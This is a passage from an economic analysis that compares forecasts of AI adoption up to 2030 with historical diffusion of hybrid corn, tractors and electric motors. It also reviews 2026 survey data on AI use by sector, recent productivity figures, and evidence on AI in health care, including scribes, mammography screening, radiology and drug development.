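$$\ln\frac{P}{K-P} = a + bt$$

Two observations and a ceiling are therefore enough to calculate the speed, $b$. Adoption takes about $4.4/b$ years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which is about 4.4 years at a speed of 1 and 44 years at a speed of 0.1.

The curve summarises data but does not explain them. Griliches, the economist who brought it into the study of farm technology, described time in this curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that use rises as the years pass, whatever happens to prices or wages. A speed measured in one decade can change in the next.

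### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the curve to data from 31 American states. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines of corn, yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. Six of the states show how much the pattern varied.

| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Speed, b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
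| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 12 | 95% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 13 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 9 | 80% |

When farmers in a region began planting hybrid corn depended on the seed companies. The crossing method that made hybrids practical was developed in Connecticut in 1918, but commercial production expanded rapidly in Iowa and Illinois, which had far more corn land and so a larger market for seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, because a plant suited to one growing season often fails in another. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s, so their late start doesn't show that they were reluctant. When Griliches grouped districts by the year hybrids arrived, the correlation between that year and the density of corn land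 was −0.82. Averaging tends to inflate correlations, and across individual states it was only −0.44, but seed company executives also told him that they entered the biggest markets first.

Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. A 20 percent improvement adds ten bushels to an acre that yields fifty, but only four to an acre that yields twenty. Corn yields before hybrids arrived and the amount of corn per farm accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states.

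The same two measures accounted for 71 percent of the variation in states' ceilings. Switching to hybrid corn was profitable for every farmer in the heart of the Corn Belt, but in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic, it was profitable only on better or irrigated land. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that use in those western areas had settled at 30 to 60 percent.

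Griliches could not fully separate the effect of profit from that of poverty on how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn, because farmers with poor corn land were usually poor themselves. But adding an index of living standards did not improve his explanation of the speed of adoption, and farmers on the western plains adopted slowly even though they were not especially poor.

His results imply that AI adoption in a hospital or utility should be counted from the year someone sells a system fit for its work, which may be long after the underlying model appears. They also cast doubt on the assumption by Korinek and colleagues that adoption will eventually reach 100 percent of affected work, because AI may never be profitable for plenty of that work, as with the dry land in Nebraska.

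### Tractors

The share of American farms with a tractor was 3.6 percent in 1920, 23 percent in 1940 and 72 percent in 1959, according to USDA's *Specified Farm Equipment for the United States*. Many economists have thought this too slow, because cost studies suggested that far more farms would have profited from a tractor in the 1920s than had one.

Tractors spread slowly partly because those of 1920 were much worse than later ones. Early models could plough, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). Improvements to a machine that farmers were already buying spread much faster than the machine itself. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, were on 95 percent of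 new tractors within six years.

Wages also affected how fast tractors spread, because horses need more labour than tractors and so are favoured when labour is cheap. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread fastest. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers could rent any equipment and always chose the cheapest method. Given actual wages, prices and tractor quality, the model closely reproduced the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960. When they held wages at their 1910 level, it had about 30 percent too few tractors by the late 1950s. Holding tractor quality at its 1910 level made the shortfall severe.

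Researchers disagree about how much the horses that farmers already owned slowed the spread of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that falling horse prices made it cheaper to keep using horses, which delayed tractors somewhat. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, horse prices hardly matter, because the animal was a small part of the cost of working with horses. The switch was clearly gradual. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, often for jobs the tractor did badly.

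Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of their model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so the real test is how well it fits the years in between. It fits them well, but the success of a model with no obstacles to adoption does not prove that there were none. It does show that slow adoption can be a sensible response to a technology that is not yet worth its price. A forecaster who blames every delay on habit or regulation will underestimate how quickly people adopt a technology once it is worth buying.

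### Factory electrification and the productivity J-curve

Electric power reached American cities in the early 1880s, but factories didn't see its main benefit until about forty years later. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) estimated that electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and about half of it roughly two decades later.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, which favoured cramped, multi-storey buildings. Owners who first bought electric motors often used them to turn the same shafts, and saved little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and switch off the ones they did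 not need. But few owners would demolish a serviceable factory, so the new layouts arrived mainly as firms built new plants. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed around half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

David told this history partly to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned a similar idea into a theory of measurement. Suppose a firm takes five of its hundred staff off their usual work to redesign its procedures around AI. It sells about 5 percent less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but national accounts mostly leave out investment of this kind. Later the firm sells more with no visible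 increase in its capital, and its measured productivity rises more than its true productivity. Plotted over time, the dip and recovery look like a letter J. They estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16 percent.

A J-curve therefore contains two delays. Output really is lower while staff reorganise, and the statistics also leave out part of what those staff are creating. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are equally compatible with a large later gain and with no gain at all. The 2030 scenarios have no dip, because in them each use of AI produces its full saving immediately. If 60 percent of affected work moved to AI within three and a half years, almost every office would be reorganising at once, and some of the extreme scenario's measured gain would probably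 come after 2030.

### Adoption lags between countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Lags ranged from over a century for steam and motor ships to less than two decades for personal computers. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in how long technologies took to arrive.

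The average lag of 45 years measures how long countries took to start using a technology, and most countries have already started using AI. The average is therefore no reason to expect AI to take 45 years to spread through American offices. It matters more for forecasts of world output, such as those from the GATE model, because AI use that starts early in rich countries still has to spread to poor ones.

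They also found that newer technologies arrived sooner, which supports people who expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. But the quickest technologies in the sample, such as computers and mobile phones, needed less construction than railways or power stations, so the trend may not hold for robots or transmission lines.

### Four causes of delay

These histories contain four causes of delay, and cheaper intelligence would not shorten all of them equally.

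Of the causes of slow adoption, AI progress most directly addresses low early profit. Farmers bought tractors once the machines could do more jobs and labour was expensive, and hybrid seed spread quickly through Iowa because farmers gained so much from it. For farmers in Kansas, Griliches estimated the return at 300 to 1,000 percent of the extra cost of seed. Similarly, an AI system becomes worth using in more places when it makes fewer mistakes or costs less to run. But buyers who expect a better machine next year have a reason to wait, which Manuelli and Seshadri include in their calculation of what a tractor costs. AI may also hold down the wages it competes with, making it less worthwhile to replace people. In the extreme scenario, cognitive pay ends 11.5 percent below its path without AI. That difference is small compared with a 55 percent saving per use, but it could matter where the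 saving is marginal.

The replacement of long-lived equipment is much harder to speed up with AI. The owner of a working steam locomotive or a factory with overhead shafts has already paid for it, so a replacement saves money only if its total cost, including the purchase price, is lower than the running costs of the old equipment. Better AI can make replacement more attractive, but it does not make existing equipment, such as a turbine, wear out sooner. It can also sometimes improve the old equipment, as rubber tyres did for tractors.

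AI can do only part of the work of complementary investment. It can write new procedures, convert old records, design the floor plan and train staff, but people still have to do the construction, and a manager has to decide who loses a department. In a business that handles mainly documents, AI could plausibly do much of the reorganising itself, which would make the dip in the productivity J-curve shallower and shorter than it was for computers. Factories and hospitals have less to gain from this.

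The remaining cause is learning and coordination. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, and he had to wait until harvest to see the result. AI can speed up the exchange of information and adapt a product to local conditions more quickly than corn breeders could. It cannot make the harvest come sooner or show this year how a patient will be doing in five years. Coordination also involves people who may not want the change. According to Griliches, some states used their police powers to protect local seed producers from large outside companies, and better seed would not have removed that obstacle.

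AI should therefore spread fastest where it runs on existing computers, is profitable from the first day and produces visible results quickly. Much of the work in banking, software and administration fits this description. So does the paperwork in hospitals and power companies, but most of their physical work doesn't.

### The speed each scenario requires

With a ceiling of 100 percent, the extreme scenario's rise from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years requires a speed of:

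$$b = \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4) - \ln(0.1/0.9)}{3.5} = \frac{0.405 + 2.197}{3.5} \approx 0.74$$

At that speed, the share would pass 50 percent in mid-2029 and 90 percent in 2032. The same calculation gives 0.51 for the substantial scenario and 0.23 for the modest one.

To compare these with other technologies, the table below applies the formula to the start and end of each series, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. In a survey cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, and the table uses these figures for generative AI. Appel and colleagues also note that the first mass-market personal computer appeared in 1981 and that it took another twenty years for most American homes to have one. The range for computers assumes that 1 to 5 percent of homes had one at the start.

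| Technology or scenario | What the share measures | Speed, b | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Corn land | 1.02 | 4 |
| **AI, extreme scenario** | Affected work | 0.74 | 6 |
| **AI, substantial scenario** | Affected work | 0.51 | 9 |
| Generative AI, 2023–25 | Employees who use it at work | 0.49 | 9 |
| Hybrid corn, Tennessee | Corn land | 0.34 | 13 |
| **AI, modest scenario** | Affected work | 0.23 | 19 |
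| Personal computers, 1981–2001 | Homes | 0.15–0.23 | 19–30 |
| Electric motors, 1899–1919 | Factory power | 0.15 | 30 |
| Tractors, 1920–59 | Farms | 0.11 | 40 |

In larger samples, most technologies fall in the lower half of this table. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations that took 15 years on average to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, and another of 265 in which most took between 15 and 30 years. Those times correspond to speeds of about 0.15 to 0.29. They probably overstate how fast earlier technologies spread, since technologies that never caught on have no 10-to-90 percent time to include.

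The modest scenario is therefore ordinary by historical standards. The substantial scenario requires AI to spread through work about as fast as it recently spread among workers. The extreme scenario requires faster adoption than either, though hybrid corn spread even faster in Iowa.

Iowa is a generous comparison, however, for three reasons. The first is that it was a single state with fairly uniform farms, whereas the scenario's 60 percent is an average over the whole US economy. Griliches pointed out that when places differ, their combined adoption curve is flatter than the separate ones. If two equal sectors both adopt AI at a speed of 1, close to Iowa's, but one starts six years after the other, together they take almost nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with just over four for each alone. To match the extreme scenario's six years, they would have to start within about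 three years of each other. Hybrid corn reached 10 percent of its ceiling in Georgia twelve years later than in Iowa.

The required speed also depends on the ceiling. If AI is never worth using on 30 percent of the affected work, the ceiling is 70 percent, and reaching 60 percent by 2030 requires a speed of 1.02, the same as Iowa's.

The work that AI can affect also expands, from 14 percent of all work to 50 percent. Even if people did all of the original 14 percent with AI by 2030, reaching the scenario's total of 30 percent of all work would require them to use it for 44 percent of the work that AI became able to affect after mid-2026. Measured against all cognitive work, the share done with AI rises from about 2 percent to 48 percent, which is a speed of 1.06. On that measure, the whole economy would have to adopt AI slightly faster than the fastest state adopted hybrid corn.

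### Users and intensity of use

The table's rows measure different things. The rows for homes with a computer and farms with a tractor count users, while those for corn land and factory power are closer to measuring how much people use a technology, as the diffusion share does. Counting users makes past technologies seem to have spread too fast if use normally keeps growing long after people first adopt, but too slowly if the heaviest users adopt first.

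In Iowa, the share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed ran ahead of the share of land planted with it, because farmers started with a few acres. With tractors, the share of farms that had one lagged behind tractors' share of pulling power. In 1940, only 23 percent of American farms had a tractor, but Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 65 percent of the pulling power available on farms. Larger farms had bought tractors first, and a tractor could do the work of several horses.

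When tractor adoption is measured by power instead of by number of farms, its speed rises from 0.11 to 0.14, and the time from 10 to 90 percent falls from about 40 years to 32. That is still far slower than the extreme scenario. Power also measures capacity rather than work done. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, separates the number of farms using tractors from the range of jobs they used them for, and finds delays in both.

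Counting users has another weakness, which shows in the tractor's last decade of rapid growth. Between 1950 and 1959 the share of farms with a tractor rose from 47 to 72 percent, but the number of farms with one rose by only 6 percent. The share rose mostly because the total number of farms fell. The number of tractors grew by 42 percent, as farms that had one bought another. A technology can take over an industry because its users expand and other firms close, even if few firms newly adopt it. AI could spread this way among law firms or software companies, but it is less likely to among hospitals and electricity networks, which rarely close because a rival is more efficient.

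The distinction affects how to read the fast growth in AI users. Most surveys count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who delegates half their job to it. Korinek and colleagues allow for this by starting the diffusion share at 10 percent, below the 18 percent of firms that already used AI in late 2025.

The extreme scenario requires more employees to use AI and each user to do more work with it. If the share of employees using AI keeps rising at a speed of 0.49, it will grow from about 52 percent in mid-2026 to 86 percent at the start of 2030. Assuming that users and non-users have similar amounts of affected work, the average user did about 19 percent of it with AI in mid-2026 and would have to do 70 percent by 2030. The number of users would grow by a factor of 1.6 and the amount each does with AI by a factor of 3.6, so most of the growth would have to come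 from deeper use, which counts of users do not measure. Appel and colleagues report a sign of deeper use, though only among one company's customers: the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months.

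## How far has AI spread in each sector so far?

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most regular count of AI use among American businesses. The bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million employers into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added a longer set of questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers. They cover 117,000 businesses, but only about one in ten of those surveyed responded, and firms that answer government surveys may not be typical.

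The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its main AI question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any of its business functions", so answers from before and after that change are not comparable. It changed the wording again in October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

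The 2025 change in the survey question broke the series, but the size of the break gives some indication of how physical industries use AI. Figures in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, imply that the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose from about 5 percent to 12 percent when the question changed. Few manufacturers can have started using AI in the weeks between the two versions, so roughly three in five of those that use AI seem to use it for something other than making their products. In professional services, such as law and accounting, the share rose proportionally less, from about 23 to 33 percent.

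### The latest sector figures

In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of all employers reported using AI, up from 17.3 percent eleven months earlier. In health care and social assistance, 27.6 percent did, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. By 1 November, under the survey's newest wording, the figure was 25.0 percent for all employers and 25.3 percent for health care. The fall in health care is probably mostly noise, since the sector's figure also jumped by more than 3 points between two consecutive surveys in November 2025. Health care averaged 25 percent over the twelve weeks to early October, a little under 2 points above the average for all employers.

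The figures below come from that series, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), Allen's note, and Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), which breaks down the winter supplement by sector. Adoption has probably risen since the older figures were collected.

| Sector | Share of firms using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Information (including software and publishing) | 39.7% | May 2026 |
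| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Professional services | about 33% | Late 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | November 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Transport | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Construction | under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |
| **All employers** | **25.0%** | **November 2026** |

The survey's figure for agriculture, also under 10 percent, is not evidence about farming, because the bureau leaves farms out of its sample. The figure covers businesses such as loggers, fishing companies and contractors who work for farmers. The bureau withheld the employment-weighted figure for this group because it doubted the quality of the data.

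The average AI adoption rate for health care may be a poor guide to hospitals, because a dental practice and a hospital chain each count as one firm, and large firms use AI much more than small ones. About 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were using it in the autumn of 2026, compared with 23 percent of those with one to four. Adoption also varies by type of care, with nursing and residential homes using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

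In the supplement, 57 percent of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the bureau's list. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Two-thirds of AI-using firms said AI only augmented their workers' tasks. Among those that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. About 96 percent of AI-using firms said AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were evenly split between increases and cuts.

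Firms with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their operations. About a fifth had concerns about safety, and a similar share did not know enough about what AI could do. Better AI could apply to more firms' operations, but some firms may also be unaware of uses that already exist.

### Firms' plans and what followed

The bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. These expectations have been fairly accurate for businesses as a whole. At the start of 2025, under the old wording, about 9 percent expected to use AI, and Allen found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. In the winter supplement, 18 percent of firms were using AI and 22 percent expected to be within six months. From mid-May to late July 2026, between 20.6 and 21.8 percent were using it.

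More recently, slightly more firms have adopted AI than had expected to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share expecting to use AI within six months ranged from 20 to 23 percent. The share actually using it passed 23 percent in August and reached 25 percent by the start of November.

This is a better record than people who distrust company announcements might expect, but these forecasts are easy to get right because most firms that expect to be using AI in six months already use it. The published totals could also match even if some firms dropped their plans while others started using AI without having planned to. And the plans cover only whether a firm uses AI at all, not how much it uses.

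Businesses' expectations don't suggest a sudden jump in AI use. In May 2026, about 42 percent of information businesses and 39 percent of finance businesses expected to be using AI within six months, 2 to 5 percentage points more than already did. In retail, the expected rise was about 3 points.

### Why other measures are higher

Published estimates of AI use run from under 2 percent to nearly 80 percent, largely because they count different things.

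| What is counted | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | Atlanta Fed survey of executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms in four countries | Yotzov and colleagues | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
| Businesses paying for AI | Ramp | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | Census Bureau | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
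| Firms | Census Bureau | November 2026 | 25% |
| Hours worked with generative AI | Real-Time Population Survey | Spring 2026 | 6.3% |
| All work done with AI | Korinek and colleagues | Mid-2026 | 1.4% |

Firm size explains part of the gap between the survey estimates. Businesses with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent, which is still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census survey may count only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

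Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, bases its AI adoption index on which of its business customers pay AI companies. Those customers may not be representative of American businesses. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's index places health care below manufacturing and retail, while the Census survey places it above both. The missing AI features may explain the difference, because a clinic whose records system includes an AI tool could tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI without paying an AI company.

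*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, is the largest of the executive surveys. The survey covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent said their firm used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee.

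### From firms that use AI to work done with it

The scenarios use the share of work done with AI, so comparing them with the Census share of firms requires several adjustments. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure to 32 percent. The other adjustments lower it, because some employees of those firms never use AI, and the rest use it for only some of their tasks and only some of the time on those tasks.

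Korinek and colleagues give the last two of these reasons for setting the diffusion share, d, at 0.10 in mid-2026, but they don't derive the number from a formula. The 32 percent figure would fall to 10 percent if the average employee of an AI-using firm did just under a third of the affected work with AI. That is plausible, but the Census survey doesn't measure it.

In the Real-Time Population Survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question American workers every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and they used it for 6.3 percent of all workers' hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The average user therefore worked with AI for about 16 percent of their working hours, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

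In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming use the same survey to estimate the gain per use, asking users how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Those extra hours come to 2.2 percent of all hours worked, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. So workers do in 6.3 hours with AI what would take 8.5 hours without it, a gain of 0.30 in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues use the same value in their modest scenario, though the survey estimate rests on workers' own guesses.

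The two sources differ much more on how much work people do with AI. The worker survey's figure of 6.3 percent is more than four times the 1.4 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from, and already above the 4 percent they assume for 2030 in the modest scenario. Dividing the survey figure by their affected share of 14 percent would give a d of 0.45.

Some of this gap comes from definitions. Korinek and colleagues call their 14 percent figure conservative because it counts assistance at half weight, ignores tasks where people rarely use AI and relies on data from late 2025. Workers may also count an hour as assisted when AI did only a small part of the job. The true figure is probably between the two, but nobody has measured it well.

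Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on which starting point is used. The share of hours worked with AI grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half, a speed of a little under 0.3 on the scale used above for tractors and hybrid corn. If that speed continues, a starting point of 1.4 percent leads to about 4 percent of work at the beginning of 2030, as in the modest scenario. A starting point of 6.3 percent leads to about 15 percent, somewhat more than the 12 percent in the substantial scenario. To reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent, use would have to spread nearly twice as fast from the higher starting point and more than three times as fast from the lower one.

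This projection could be too low if AI systems increasingly work alone, because a survey of workers' hours may miss much of that work. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work without a person alongside.

### How deep use goes in health, energy and transport

The worker survey also provides some of the best evidence on individual jobs. Bick, Blandin, Deming and a fourth economist showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped them complete. They report wide but shallow use in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). For more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks.

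In health care, only 10 percent of licensed practical nurses use AI at work. Workers reported no use for collecting specimens from patients or assisting with procedures, which is unsurprising for physical tasks. Medical secretaries work mostly with text and records, and a common measure of exposure to AI predicts that 61 percent of them would use it, but only 17 percent do. The economists point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons for such gaps. If they are right, estimates based on what AI can do will overstate its use even in hospital offices.

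Transport has a similar divide between physical and office work, and workers reported not using generative AI to drive trucks. The survey does not cover driverless vehicles, which use other kinds of AI and have no driver to question.

The evidence for energy is thinner. In *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry*, Poleg reports that workers in utilities and mining say generative AI saves them about 1 percent of their hours, compared with 3 to 4 percent in information, finance and professional services. Poleg warns that the samples for single industries are small, so the order of the industries is more reliable than the exact figures. Even so, a gap of this size fits the Census finding that AI has spread least where the work is physical.

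### Productivity so far

American labour productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Korinek and colleagues assume growth of about 1.7 percent a year without AI, roughly 0.4 points below the latest year's growth.

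Not all of the difference can be credited to AI, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) also discusses the possibility that changes in the immigrant workforce have distorted the count of hours worked. TFP, which allows for extra equipment, grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025, its second year of slowing growth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That is slightly below the 1 percent growth that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI.

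Estimates of AI's contribution to productivity differ about as much as estimates of its use. The starting values in the 2030 scenarios imply that AI had raised TFP by 0.3 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, too little to detect in figures that vary this much from year to year. The Real-Time Population Survey team used time savings that workers reported in early 2025 to estimate that AI had raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, Quality Digest reports. The gain could be smaller because workers who finish early don't necessarily produce more.

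Executives in the American sample of Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 2.25 percent over the next three years. That is well above what most of them had seen so far, but closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one.

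## What limits the effect of AI in health care?

About a quarter of American health care employers use AI, roughly the same share as in the whole economy. How much they gain from it depends on the kind of work. A doctor can have AI write up a visit without a regulator's approval, but software that diagnoses from a scan needs official clearance, and a promising new molecule needs years of trials. A large part of the sector's work, from giving injections to helping patients out of bed, has to be done by hand.

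### Paperwork

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct, have spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* describes one large health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits within 14 months. That averages about 360 visits each, or roughly six a week. Some physicians must have started late, but the group probably still wrote up most of their visits themselves.

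Estimates of the time saved vary widely, and the largest come from simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36 percent of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11 percent with one, but the visits did not become significantly shorter. Emergency doctors in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* spent 73 seconds (28 percent) less on each patient's notes. That would save about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift with 20 patients if they used the scribe for every patient.

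The emergency study compared visits with and without a scribe after the fact, and such comparisons can mislead. In a study of 3,442 physicians included in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for colleagues without a scribe over the same period, so the scribe itself may have saved only about 12 seconds per note.

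Only part of the time that AI saves clinicians becomes extra care. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study at several sites where clinicians with AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system per eight hours of appointments, and saw about half an extra patient a week. The time saved is 2.8 percent of eight hours, while half a patient is about 0.6 percent of the workload of a doctor with 80 appointments a week. By that rough measure, only about a fifth of the time saved became extra care. The rest presumably went on other tasks or on going home earlier. A randomised trial in the same review found that two brands of scribe improved doctors' well-being. That may keep some of them from quitting, which would be worth a lot to a hospital, but it doesn't lower the cost of a visit this year.

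Notes are only part of the administrative burden, which is usually estimated at 15 to 30 percent of American health spending. Much of the rest is billing, where hospitals and insurers argue over what a treatment was and whether the patient needed it. AI makes these arguments easier for both sides to write. If a hospital uses it to contest twice as many refusals and the insurer uses it to refuse more claims, the software works for both, but the cost of settling a bill may not fall.

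### Clinical decisions

The best evidence on AI in diagnosis comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

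In a trial of breast cancer screening, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were no more common. Doctors later diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the results showed that AI was not appreciably worse. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44 percent fall in radiologists' reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

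American hospitals can't expect the same saving. Most of the saving in Sweden came from dropping the second reading, and in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Good evidence also takes years to gather. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, but its main result didn't come out until January 2026, because the researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers screening had missed. A hospital that insists on evidence this good will have to choose software based on how a 2021 product performed.

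In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading images within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places, about 1,200, and radiologists' average pay was nearly 50% higher than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

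One reason for the error is that radiologists do much besides reading images. In a study at three hospitals, they spent 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. If AI cut reading time by 44 percent everywhere, it would free about 16 percent of a radiologist's day. Most AI products also look for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality in the image, and a doctor still has to sign the report. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that they are concentrated in imaging, with few in many other busy specialties.

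Demand for scans has also grown as the population ages and scanners improve, and cheaper reading would encourage doctors to order still more. Employment is therefore a poor test of whether AI has made radiologists more productive. If each radiologist reads 10 percent more scans and doctors order 15 percent more, productivity has risen but hospitals still need to hire. Hinton's prediction about jobs was wrong, but its failure is weaker evidence about AI's effect on output.

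### Discovering treatments

Developing a new drug usually begins with a target, such as a protein that drives a disease. Researchers still estimate how long the remaining steps take with a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010.

| Stage | Years | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | Yes |
| Select the most promising ones | 1.5 | Yes |
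| Refine them into a candidate drug | 2.0 | Yes |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 | Partly |
| Phase I trial: safety in people | 1.5 | Little |
| Phase II trial: signs that it works | 2.5 | Mainly by finding patients faster |
| Phase III trial: proof in large groups | 2.5 | Mainly by finding patients faster |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | Partly |
| **Total** | **13.5** | |

AI helps most in the first three stages of drug development, which take 4.5 years. If it halves them and the other stages take as long as before, the total falls from 13.5 years to 11.25, or by 17 percent. Even if AI completed them instantly, the total would be nine years, and a drug for a target chosen today would reach patients at the end of 2035. A drug that starts its Phase III trial now would arrive around the end of 2030. Almost nothing that AI discovers from now on can therefore affect health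 care within the period of the 2030 scenarios.

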